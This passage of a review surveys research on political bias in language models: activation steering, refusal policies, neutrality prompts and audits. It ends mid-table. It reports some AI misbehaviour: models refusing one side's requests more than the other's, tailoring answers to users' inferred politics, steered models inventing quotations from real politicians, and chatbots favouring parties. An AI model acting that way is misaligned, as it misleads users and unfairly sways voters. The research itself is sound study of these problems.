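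Several studies find that political directions form around the middle of the model. In Tam's experiment, the earliest layers could barely separate the parties, and the signal stabilised at layer 14 of 32. *Persona Perspectives* (2026), which prompted models to adopt liberal and conservative viewpoints, found that consistent representations formed only after the halfway point. Late layers can still classify text well but are poor places to steer, because few layers remain to act on the change. Kim and colleagues found that steering the middle-to-last layers had almost no effect. Tam chose layer 18 as a compromise.

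### Steering left and right

To steer the three models, Kim and colleagues added each probe's weights to the output of its head at every token:

x′ = x + α × s × θ

Here s is the standard deviation of the head's activations, and it scales the change to the head's usual range. The researchers steered between 16 and 96 heads at a time and varied α from −30 to 30, producing 1,134 essays on nine issues. GPT-4o rated the essays on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, and its ratings of a sample closely matched those of ten human raters from across the political spectrum.

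Without steering, all three models wrote essays on the liberal side of the scale's midpoint. Steering moved the essays in the intended direction, though not reliably. When the team steered at least 64 heads, the correlation between steering strength (α) and an essay's rated slant was 0.607 for Llama 2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. Strength therefore accounted for roughly 37% of the variation in slant for Llama 2 and about 15% for the other two. Steering had the most effect on essays about immigration and abortion, and the least on those about free speech and trust in science.

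Steering also changed how much the models wrote. On gun control and climate change, essays steered to the left were considerably longer than those steered to the right. A developer who used steering to correct an obvious political lean could therefore introduce a less visible bias, with the model covering one side in more depth.

Gurgurov and colleagues measured the politics of seven models in 14 languages but tried steering on only one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, in five languages. At each attention head, they computed the difference between the model's mean activations on 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts, then steered the 256 heads that best separated the two sets. In English, the model's position on the Political Compass Test moved in the intended direction under all 11 wordings of the prompt. The vectors computed from English texts also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian,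 Slovenian and French, so the model's political direction is at least partly shared between languages.

The cost was much higher in Turkish, Romanian and French than in English or Slovenian. These are the average numbers of refusals and irrelevant answers to the quiz's 62 statements, at a strength of 25:

| Language | Before steering | Steered towards conservative | Steered towards liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
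| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

In Turkish, steering the model towards the liberal side left fewer than half of its answers usable, so its position on the compass is based only on those. Turkish answers broke down when the model was steered in one direction, and Romanian answers when it was steered in the other. A steering strength that is safe in one language may therefore make answers unusable in another.

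### Steering towards neutrality

Kim and Gurgurov both showed that they could push a model to either side, but neither team tried to bring one to the centre. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) attempted this in *Steering Towards Fairness*. They turned the statements of the Political Compass Test into pairs of opposed prompts and used logistic regression to find directions at five layers of two models, one from DeepSeek and one from Mistral. They computed separate directions for social and economic questions and for each language, including English, Urdu and Punjabi.

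The team compared two ways of steering. In the single-layer version, the software adds a layer's own vector at that layer. In the ensemble version, it combines the five vectors into one and adds the result at all five layers:

v_ensemble = Σ (qₗ / Σq) × vₗ

The team then rescaled this vector to length 1. The quality score qₗ gives more weight to layers where the probe is accurate and the two sides are far apart.

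| Method | Reduction in social bias | Reduction in economic bias |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer vector | Under 5% | About 28–30% at best |
| Ensemble | About 50% | Under 5% |

It is unclear why each method worked on only one kind of question. The comparison is also uneven because, at the same strength, the ensemble steers the model at five layers and the single vector at only one.

The larger problem is the bias measure, which counts words from two lists:

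bias = (n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of words from each side's list. The progressive list includes "equality" and "rights", and the conservative list includes "heritage" and "stability". An essay attacking "traditional" values therefore scores as conservative. An answer with none of the listed words scores zero, the same as a balanced one, so a steered model could lower its score just by writing more vaguely. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that keyword lists can miss subtle bias.

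They also scored the quality of each answer, starting from 1 and subtracting points if it was very short or long, repeated too many words or contained no grammatical sentence. Steered answers in Urdu and Punjabi scored about 0.85 to 0.9, but quality fell on Punjabi economic prompts, and the ensemble lowered it for the Mistral model. This score measures fluency, so a well-formed answer to a different question could still score 1.

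A separate classifier rated how strongly the models' Urdu answers agreed or disagreed with the statements. On economic questions, Mistral's score went from 2.5 to 0.0 and DeepSeek's from −1.0 to 0.0. A vector that always pushes towards the same side could not produce shifts in opposite directions, so either the vectors pushed the two models in opposite directions or steering made both less committal.

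Tam tested projection by removing the partisan direction at layer 18 while Llama 3.1 8B completed sentences on contested subjects. A sentence about Bernie Sanders became a bland biographical note, but the model completed "Medicare for All would" with a conservative criticism, and its sentence about repealing Obamacare still leaned left. Tam concludes that projection reduces partisan content but is "not a guarantee of neutrality".

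Tam offers three explanations: the model's lean may be spread across its weights instead of lying along one direction, other partisan directions may remain, or later layers may rebuild what layer 18 lost. The worked example suggests a fourth, that zero was not the political midpoint for these sentences.

Steering may also be poorly suited to making a model treat two sides equally. *DSO*, a 2026 conference paper on social bias in models that interpret images, observes that current steering methods work poorly when the aim is equal outcomes across demographic groups. Equal treatment requires the right amount of steering for each prompt, whereas making a model more conservative only requires steering it in the right direction.

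### Whether one left-right direction is enough

A single direction assumes that left-wing positions on every subject go together. They often do not. France's National Front, usually described as far right, has supported left-leaning economic policies. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, therefore divided left and right into four dimensions:

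| Dimension | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Society | Progress | Tradition |

They gathered 970 news headlines and had GPT-4o write about 10,000 left-leaning and right-leaning statements about them. They then computed a direction for each dimension in eight open models using three methods: the difference of means, logistic regression, and the main direction of variation in the differences between paired statements.

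Some directions overlapped in ways that would mislead a developer. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing position, had a similarity of 0.85 with the direction for civil authority, a right-wing one. (A similarity of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated.) A developer who pushed the model towards economic equality at that layer would also push it towards civil authority. By layer 28 the similarity had fallen to −0.17.

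The 0.85 overlap comes from the third method, which was the least accurate at recognising a statement's politics, and from an early layer, where the model's activations for left-leaning and right-leaning statements hardly differ. It may therefore reflect the method and the layer as much as how the model represents politics.

The stronger evidence for several directions comes from a test on new data. A single left-right probe classified statements like those in its training set almost as well as the four specialised probes did. On statements from a political quiz and a media-bias site, the single probe's accuracy dropped, while the specialised probes remained accurate. A single direction can therefore look adequate when it is tested only on text similar to its training data.

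Tam found a similar mixture inside the partisan direction by breaking it into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few learned features. Five of the ten most important features were recognisable themes that appeared almost entirely in one party's tweets, such as voting rights among Democrats, or taxes, immigration enforcement and censorship among Republicans. Another responded to angry rhetoric from either party. Removing the direction would weaken all these features together, including some that have little to do with which side the text favours.

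One direction works fairly well for telling Democratic text from Republican text, because the American parties divide along the same left-right line on most issues. It works less well for correcting a model that leans left on one subject and right on another, or for countries with more than two main parties. Kim and colleagues suggest that, where politics is less polarised, several reference positions may describe ideology better than a line. Nourji (2026) has begun testing the question outside the United States by probing for left-right ideology in the European Parliament.

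### How steering compares with other methods on social bias

The best comparison of steering with other techniques concerns social bias, meaning stereotypes about groups such as women or older people. Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Perspectives*, took Mistral 7B and computed a steering vector for each of eight kinds of bias, from 300 pairs of prompts each. They compared the vectors with three alternatives:

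- a prompt asking for fair and unbiased answers without stereotypes
- Self-Debias, in which the model writes several answers and checks each for bias
- fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter on the same data

They used three tests of bias. BBQ contains questions such as which of two people forgot a meeting, often without enough information to tell. StereoSet measures whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences, and CLEAR-Bias uses prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A fourth test, MMLU, measures general knowledge. Each bias score is an average over the kinds of bias the test covers, and higher scores are better on all four tests.

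| Method | BBQ | StereoSet | CLEAR-Bias | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 52.1 | 70.6 | 68.5 | 50.7 |
| Prompt | 61.1 | 67.3 | 73.7 | 34.4 |
| Self-Debias | 55.4 | – | 70.1 | 41.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 58.4 | 79.4 | 70.7 | 27.3 |
| Steering | 65.0 | 71.6 | 76.8 | 46.8 |

Steering had the best averages on two of the three bias tests, but fine-tuning was clearly better on StereoSet. Steering also lowered general knowledge scores the least, by 3.9 points. On religious bias in BBQ, steering scored 58.0, against 65.7 for the prompt and 62.0 for Self-Debias, contrary to the abstract's claim that it beat both in every case.

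The comparison may also make the alternatives look worse than they are. MMLU questions have four options, so the fine-tuned model's score of 27.3% is barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. Siddique and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too narrowly. A developer would normally notice such a low score and retrain with milder settings. The result shows that careless fine-tuning does more damage than tuned steering, but it doesn't show that steering is safer in general.

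The gains also do not automatically carry over to politics. In half of the BBQ questions, the right answer is that nobody can tell, so a vector that makes the model more willing to say so will raise its score on that half. A request for the best argument for a wealth tax cannot be correctly answered that way. Kim, Gurgurov, Nadeem, Hu and Tam did not use MMLU or a similar test, so their studies do not show how much political steering reduces a model's general knowledge.

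### Strength and side effects

Steering works only within a limited range of strengths. In the social bias experiment, accuracy on BBQ peaked at a strength of 1.6 and then fell, as steering began to damage the model's ability to answer questions. Kim and colleagues found that text became incoherent or incomplete beyond a strength of 30 in either direction. The studies scale their vectors differently, so these numbers are not comparable, and a developer has to find the limit for each model.

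Hu and colleagues show how narrow the range of usable steering strengths can be. They asked Mistral 7B whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth and steered it to the right. At a strength of 1.5, the model gave a muddled answer that mixed support for inheritance with a wish for everyone to have access to money. At 2, it endorsed inheritance enthusiastically, and at 2.5 it produced a string of phrases such as "agree with the view that believe that support".

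Even weak steering can make a model invent quotations. The weakest push Tam tried, which was to the right, led the model to attribute an invented quotation on healthcare, including a figure for the tax increase, to a real Republican congressman. Pushes to the left produced invented statements by Democratic politicians and public health officials. The direction seems to encode who tends to speak for each side as well as the opinions. These errors are harder for a reader to catch than garbled text because the speaker is real and the position is plausible.

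Tam's steering also changed answers to some questions that do not mention politics. When asked where in the United States to move, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and other inexpensive cities when steered right. Answers about cars and home energy were largely unaffected. A developer could limit such effects by steering only when a classifier detects a political question, but the classifier would also have to flag questions about where to move, because the answers can have a political side.

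A model's earlier training can counteract steering. Hu and colleagues asked a Mistral model about taxing the rich and examined its most likely next word at each layer. When they steered the model to the right, that word was "negative" in the later layers, but the last two layers replaced it with "subject", the beginning of a reply that the question is subjective. The final answer can therefore look neutral even when the activations in earlier layers are still politically slanted.

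### Access to the weights and use in products

Steering requires access to the model's activations, which in practice means having its weights. The developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could steer their own models, but customers and outside researchers cannot, so Tam and the other university researchers used open models, none with more than about 8 billion weights. Larger models may represent politics differently or be harder to steer. *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024) describes how Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet along features, some of them political.

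Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Tam's project took more than 1,000 hours on graphics processors, but much of that was spent developing the method, and Siddique and colleagues needed only 300 pairs of prompts per vector. Once the vector exists, adding it to the activations takes almost no computation.

No developer is publicly known to use a political direction to make a commercial chatbot more neutral. Tam suggests removing the direction in deployed models, but only as a correction for future research to test. If a company did this, outsiders would find it hard to detect. A federal agency that asks for a chatbot's system prompt gets instructions an official can read. A steering vector, however, is a list of several thousand numbers, and reversing their signs would push the model the other way. Gurgurov and colleagues say that anyone who uses such steering in a product should disclose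 it.

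## Declining to give political opinions

Unlike activation steering, declining to give opinions is already common in commercial chatbots. It is the most direct remedy for overt lean, since a model that states no position cannot state a biased one. But a model can decline in four ways, which leave the user with very different amounts of help. The requests and replies in this table are invented:

| Behaviour | Request | Reply |
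|---|---|---|
| Refusing the topic | "Who is running for the Senate here?" | "I can't help with that." |
| Declining only to state a personal view | "Should abortion be legal?" | The main arguments on each side, with no verdict |
| Answering a nearby question | "Who should I vote for?" | A link to an official website on how to vote |
| Refusing one-sided material | "Write an op-ed against gun control." | A refusal, or an essay that gives both sides |

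NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes two ways ChatGPT responded to Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter. When he first raised politics, it said it couldn't help. In September 2026 it still wouldn't tell him how to vote, but it offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose and went through their records on immigration with him.

In 2024, Grok falsely posted that ballot deadlines had passed in nine states, and it repeated the error for ten days. Engadget's *X's Grok chatbot now directs election queries to Vote.gov* reports that an update then redirected users with election queries to Vote.gov, a government-backed site.

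### How developers produce these behaviours

Training can produce all four, if raters or a grader reward the model for declining where the developer's rules call for it. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, the political scientist Joan Timoneda (2026) tested whether this restraint is specific to politics by having scripted users reveal their views to six AI systems and then ask a question. Every system shifted its answer towards the user's taste when asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but five of the six mostly declined to take a position on abortion. The systems can therefore give opinions and agree with users, but hold back on some subjects.

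A system prompt can change how a model declines without retraining, and a company can use one prompt in its app and a different one, or none, for its API customers. However, when *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* tested Anthropic's public even-handedness prompt on Claude models, sentiment consistency rose but helpfulness consistency fell at roughly the same rate.

A filter works outside the model. It may be a classifier that blocks certain requests before the model receives them, or software that changes an answer before the user sees it. Filters are best suited to refusing whole topics, because a classifier only has to recognise the subject. If the answer should explain the arguments without giving a verdict, the model has to write it.

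Timoneda points out that outsiders usually cannot tell which of these steps caused a refusal. If the app declines and the API answers, the cause may be a prompt or filter in the app, but the app and the API may also run different versions of the model.

### The developers' published rules

Timoneda considers OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's statement on even-handedness the most explicit public rules on political answers. OpenAI's rules discourage refusing to discuss a topic. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* encourages thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* by Maginative quotes a blunter line, that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". The Model Spec in force in July 2026 had the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits".

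Under OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec, the model should present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum but must not help with "the targeted manipulation of political views", according to thezvi's commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. These rules would seem to allow a one-sided op-ed against gun control but not a campaign that exploits the fears of a particular group of voters.

Anthropic aims for Claude to be even-handed by withholding its own views on contested subjects while still discussing them and arguing for most viewpoints on request. xAI's leaders have presented Grok as an alternative to chatbots they considered too "woke", though in 2023 they also promised to make it more neutral.

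Timoneda notes that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's document covers what the model should do when it has worked out a user's politics from the conversation. A model could follow the published rules in every conversation and still answer some users more readily than others.

### The case for declining

Political choices are the user's to make, and a chatbot that gives its opinion may replace the user's judgement instead of informing it. Anthropic has said that its answers should help users "reach their own conclusions", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

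The number of users strengthens the argument. A Pew survey cited by IBTimes UK found that 8% of US adults used chatbots for election information, and that 40% of this group wanted help with voting choices. That is about 3% of adults, or roughly eight million people. A chatbot that nearly always picked the same party would influence them all in the same direction, whereas if they each asked a different friend, the friends' leanings would partly cancel out.

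Experiments suggest that conversations with chatbots can change votes. The Spokesman-Review reports that a brief conversation with a trained chatbot instructed to persuade was about four times as persuasive as television ads from recent presidential elections. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* cites another experiment, with 935 voters, in which brief conversations reduced stated support for Trump among about 20% of his supporters, even though the researchers had not asked the models to persuade anyone. A rule against stating opinions may therefore not be enough to prevent influence.

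Developers also have a less principled reason to make their models decline. Critics can quote a model's direct answer on abortion as the company's position, and a model that gives thousands of acceptable answers may still give a few embarrassing ones.

### The case against

A model that refuses election questions can deprive voters of useful information. A Stanford team built an AI voter guide on data from Ballotpedia, a non-partisan election reference site, and tested it with 2,474 voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that users became more likely to say they would vote, felt less hostility towards the other party and chose candidates closer to their policy preferences than a comparison group did. The team was evaluating its own tool, and a general chatbot without carefully chosen data might do worse.

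Declining to answer probably hurts voters most in minor races. Several voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for these races, which get little news coverage. Someone who gets no answer has to fall back on other sources, such as a party leaflet or a partisan news channel, which helps whichever side those sources favour. But Rafael Batista of Johns Hopkins University warned that a chatbot that does answer may select information that reinforces the way a voter already leans.

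Refusals also frustrate users, who may rephrase the question or switch to a less careful product. These objections apply mainly to refusing a topic or answering a different question. A model that withholds only its own opinion can still report how candidates voted and explain what each side argues, so users still get most of the information and can decide for themselves.

### Unequal refusals

A refusal policy is biased if the model applies it more often to one side. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* reports how GPT-5.5 responded when asked to criticise Christianity and, separately, Islam. The model wrote a long critique of Christianity under ten headings, including abuse cover-ups, colonialism and resistance to science. For Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack on Islam or any religion". It then gave a much shorter critique, including of blasphemy laws and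 extremist movements, and stressed the difference between criticising ideas and condemning Muslims.

The model's stated rule covered every religion, but the model did not apply it to Christianity. A developer might defend taking extra care with a religious minority, but the stated rule made no such distinction.

This is only one example, and a model's answers vary between attempts. The paper's claim of unequal treatment is based on averages over 50 pairs of topics, on which GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for sentiment consistency and 76.3% for helpfulness consistency. The grader marks each answer separately for helpfulness, so the second score shows that GPT-5.5 often gave less than full help, but not whether it helped one side less than the other. Neither average shows which side the model favoured.

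A model's overall refusal rate is a poor measure of bias. *Poli-Bias* gave models pairs of matching requests about international conflicts. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, refused 21.1% of requests outright, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B refused 22.2%. However, GPT-OSS-120B refused one request but not the other in only 3.8% of pairs, compared with 18.0% for Qwen3.5-122B.

Refusals can also depend on who is asking. In Timoneda's experiment, each user made several remarks that revealed a view on abortion, asked whether it should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 3% of its answers to everyone else. Some of the positions it took with strongly conservative users were liberal and some were conservative, so it was not simply agreeing with them. The refusal rates are high partly because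 Timoneda counted answers that described both sides without endorsing either as refusals. Anthropic would regard many such answers as correct.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models short biographies of their users. The refusal rates of two Llama models varied by 8 to 17 percentage points with the user's ideology or race, and by 2 to 6 points with gender, age or education. Refusal rates also varied by topic. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of prompts about abortion, but 4.5% about Gaza and 2.5% about Ukraine.

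Language and wording can have an even larger effect. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models how they would vote in Swiss referendums. In German, Gemini refused 98% of the brief questions but only 13% when the researchers supplied the full context. Grok refused more often with the extra context, declining 50–73% of questions in French and 22–27% in German.

### How a refusal can hide a lean

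Researchers commonly score a refusal at the midpoint of a political scale, which can make a biased model look centrist. Timoneda's results on abortion show how much bias this can hide. The scale runs from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The last two columns give the lowest and highest average positions among groups of users, counting only answers that took a position.

| System | Refusals | Lowest group average | Highest group average |
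|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 | 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 | 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 | 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 | 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | – | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | – | – |

Grok's average position for strongly conservative users was 0.07, close to a total ban. If 85% of its answers to them were refusals scored at 5, its overall score would be

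0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 0.07 = 4.26

which is inside the range of 4 to 6 that Timoneda had defined in advance as neutral. The positions of the systems that mostly refused rest on few answers, 122 in Grok's case, so they are less certain than GPT-5.5's.

A model that always declines to give its opinion when asked can still reveal a lean earlier in the conversation. Google's Gemma never took a position when users asked about abortion directly. But when strongly liberal users only described their views, the lean of its replies rose from 6.04 to 7.03 over the first three remarks, then returned to the middle.

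The gap between refusing and choosing was much larger in the Convovo study of October 2026. The consumer apps at first named nobody, but through the API, Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%. These percentages measure how consistently each model chose a party, not how strongly it preferred that party, because even a slight preference can decide nearly every race when a model is forced to choose.

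Tapan Parikh, who led the study, then reran 30 races without internet search, at the request of the news site TechCrunch. According to IBTimes UK, the GPT model chose 24 Democrats and one Republican and declined five times. Grok declined 27 times and chose Democrats in the other three races. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference came from its weights and Grok's from its search terms and sources. With search on, Grok had cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Retraining might therefore correct GPT's lean, but correcting Grok's would require changing how it searches.

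In the test, however, each API request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*. Those tokens may have contained instructions that affected the results.

Later evidence partly supports OpenAI's reply that most people use its consumer app, which declines to tell them how to vote. In the last days before the November midterms, Princeton researchers sent questions through the ChatGPT accounts of 160 users in five states. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

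The same audit found a small slant in what the answers emphasised. When ChatGPT could draw on its memory of earlier conversations, its answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. For Democrats, the shift was largest on requests for voting advice, at 0.24. With memory on, 48% of answers to Democrats named the Republican candidate first, down from 56% with it off. These results are preliminary, and they compare ChatGPT with and without memory, so they do not show whether the app shares the preference for Democrats that Convovo found through the API.

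Danish researchers found larger differences even without open endorsements. The University of Copenhagen reports that the chatbots they tested recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often, while some models never suggested the Conservatives or Venstre as a first choice. Because the favoured parties come from the left, centre and right, a left-right score could miss the pattern.

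### Checking a refusal policy

A developer or an outside tester can check a refusal policy in three steps.

1. **Swap the sides.** Write paired prompts and send each one in a new conversation.
2. **Count the refusals by side.** Record separately the pairs in which the model refuses both requests, only the left's or only the right's. Count partial refusals too, such as GPT-5.5's reply about Islam.
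3. **Ask indirectly.** Look for a lean in tasks that do not ask for an opinion, such as comparing candidates or listing the most important issues in a race.

Suppose a model receives 100 pairs of requests, each with one from the left and one from the right. It refuses both requests in 30 pairs, only the right's in 14, and only the left's in 4. Its overall refusal rate is 39% (78 of 200 requests), but the imbalance appears only in the 18 pairs where it refused just one side. If it were equally likely to refuse either side in those pairs, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time.

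For the indirect questions, the tester can compare which candidate the model names first, what it searches for and which sources it cites. Timoneda's users discussed abortion and then asked about gun control, which tested whether the model applied what it had inferred about their politics to a new subject.

The tester should repeat all three steps in the consumer app and through the API, in each language the product supports, and with users who have revealed different politics. The tester should also repeat them for each new release. Timoneda found that between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, the system stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but continued to accommodate conservatives, while its average position hardly changed.

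## Balanced-answer instructions and templates

When a user asks about abortion or taxes, most developers want the model to give a balanced answer, one that sets out several viewpoints without endorsing any. They can ask for this in a system prompt, supply a template with a slot for each side, or reward balanced answers in training. An instruction to "present both sides" is not enough on its own, because it leaves out most of the details that make an answer fair or slanted.

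### What the instruction has to settle

The developer first has to decide which questions call for several views. Anthropic's criterion, a lack of empirical or moral consensus, covers abortion but not the opening hours of a polling station. Many questions mix facts and values. A debate about tariffs, for example, involves both the empirical question of how they affect prices and the value judgment of whether protecting an industry is worth higher prices. If the criterion is applied too broadly, the model creates false balance on factual questions.

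Next comes the choice of views. Fisher and colleagues took their idea of reasonable pluralism from the philosopher John Rawls, who deliberately left "reasonable" vague. They relate it to Overton pluralism, a term from Sorensen and colleagues (2024). The Overton window is the range of opinions that a society accepts as part of normal debate, and an Overton-pluralistic answer includes every view within that range. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) splits the goal into two measures:

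coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

H is the set of views that people support or regard as defensible, M is the set of views in the model's answer, and M ∩ H is the set of views in both. Vertical bars give the number of views in a set. Coverage is low when the answer leaves out views in H, and validity is low when it includes views outside H.

The developer also has to decide how much space each view gets. Equal space gives a view held by 5% of people as many words as one held by 60%, while proportional space favours the view that is already more popular. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) argues that adding one group's view may lower another group's approval of the answer, and that longer answers are harder to read. Training may shorten the answers. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), models trained to cover several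 views wrote much shorter answers than untrained ones did when nobody set a length limit.

Order matters even within a sentence. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* gives the example of a sentence saying that a speech was well received but contained controversial claims. Reversing the two halves makes the same facts sound like praise. The paper also lists burying a point in the middle of a paragraph as a manipulation technique. A developer can have the software pick at random which side goes first, which balances the order over thousands of answers, though each user still sees only one order.

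Vocabulary is harder to randomise because terms such as "undocumented immigrant" and "illegal alien" are each associated with one side, and some disputes have no term that both sides accept. Anthropic uses the Ideological Turing Test as its standard for describing each side's views. "Opponents of abortion believe that a fetus has a right to life" passes, but "Opponents of abortion want to control women" fails because few opponents would describe themselves that way. A developer can check a description by asking people who hold the view whether they would accept it.

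Finally, the instruction has to specify whether the model should end its answer with a judgement. A model that gives no judgement can still explain which parts of a dispute could be settled by evidence.

### One question answered twice

In the hypothetical country with a 37% top rate of income tax, a user asks whether the rate should rise to 50%. A model that fills in a bare template might write:

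> This is a complex issue with strong feelings on both sides. Supporters note that a higher rate would make taxes fairer and help fund public services. However, critics claim that it would hurt the economy. It is important to consider all perspectives carefully.

With small changes, this text would do for almost any tax. It isn't neutral either, since supporters "note" two advantages and critics "claim" one drawback. A good balanced answer takes more work:

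> The top rate is now 37%. People who want 50% argue that those with the highest incomes can best afford to pay more, and that schools and hospitals need the money. People who want to cut the rate to 30% argue that workers have a right to keep most of what they earn, and that high taxes discourage work and investment. The two sides disagree partly about facts. A rate of 50% would bring in more money than 37% unless the income taxed at that rate fell by more than 26%, and forecasts differ on how far it would fall. They also disagree about how to weigh equality against a person's claim to their earnings, and better forecasts would not settle that.

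Each side now gets one moral and one practical argument, introduced with the same verb. The 26% is the difference between 50 and 37, divided by 50. The answer gives no verdict but shows the user what one would depend on. It still puts the case for higher taxes first, and it leaves out the country's third party, which wants a rate of 10%.

### How Americans judged a neutrality prompt

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford tested whether ordinary readers notice when a model follows an instruction to be neutral. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes the design. The team put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies, then showed the answers to Americans without naming the models. According to Polarization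 Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations. Respondents compared two answers at a time and reported whether one, both or neither was biased, and in which direction.

On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, and xAI's models came second. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* gives scores for two models, with negative numbers meaning a slant towards the Democrats:

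| Model | Average slant | Topics seen as left-leaning | Topics seen as right-leaning | Topics with no perceived slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | −0.17 | 27 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.02 | 6 | 3 | 21 |

The team then added a short instruction to take a neutral stance. Respondents perceived less left-leaning slant in the new answers, and the change was greatest among Republicans. They also rated the answers higher in quality, trusted them more and said they were more likely to consider using the model, although the increase in Republicans' interest was modest.

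When asked about the death penalty, for example, a model from Alibaba wrote that the United States should abolish it because it gives people no second chance. The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and respondents saw it as left-leaning. A Google model with the neutrality prompt gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

The prompted answers used words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance" more often. The bare template is also full of these words, so part of the effect may come from tone: respondents may perceive less slant because the model commits to less. The higher quality ratings count against that explanation, but survey respondents don't have to use the answers to make decisions. The questions were also mostly about values. Hall warns that users may perceive a correct factual answer as slanted, and he calls neutrality "not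 a panacea".

Readers of both parties seem to want less slant. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports that in a later round, which covered models released by late summer 2025, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that respondents had scored as unslanted. This is only a correlation, and the unslanted answers may also have been better written.

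Grimmer told Fox Business that the models could write more neutral answers when asked but could not assess bias the way the respondents did. That weakens the evidence from experiments graded by a language model, including the next two.

### Anthropic's system prompt

The prompt that Anthropic publishes for its consumer site is much more detailed than the Stanford team's instruction. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* tested a modified version of it on Claude Opus 4.7, placing it before every API request. This test used the same requests and grader as the paper's main test.

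| Claude Opus 4.7 | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the system prompt | 39.3% | 64.3% | 51.8% |
| With the system prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% | 51.6% |

Tone became 11.5 points more equal, but helpfulness fell by 11.9 points. Many answers dropped from fully to partially helpful. The team concludes that prompting alone does not remove covert bias.

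Some of the loss may be the instruction working as intended. Every request in the test invites a one-sided answer, so a model instructed to give balanced information will score lower on helpfulness. But when a request explicitly says "Argue that X is good", adding the other side also goes against Anthropic's aims for Claude. The nearly unchanged average also depends on weighting helpfulness and equal tone equally.

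### Summaries for users who ask for slant

A developer may want the model to stay neutral even when the user asks for a slant. In August 2026, *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* tested this on transcripts of 100 videos of US congressional debates. Five small open models summarised each transcript in about 100 words. Some requests were neutral, some contained charged liberal or conservative language, and some were jailbreaks, which use deceptive instructions to get around a model's safeguards. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, scored the summaries for neutrality from 1 (extremely biased) to 5 (unbiased).

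The first remedy is a prompt that makes the model reason in four steps before it writes:

1. Identify the policy under debate.
2. List the speakers' main arguments for and against it.
3. Plan a neutral opening that drops the slant the user asked for.
4. State that the summary will cover the policy and the differing views neutrally.

The second, which the team designed for jailbreaks, is self-correction. The model writes a draft and then audits it for loaded language, partisan framing and deference to the user's slant. In a third pass, it rewrites the draft using the audit and the original transcript. The team also fine-tuned the models with DPO for comparison. These are the averages across the five models:

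| Request and remedy | Neutrality of first draft | Neutrality of final summary |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral request | – | 4.24 |
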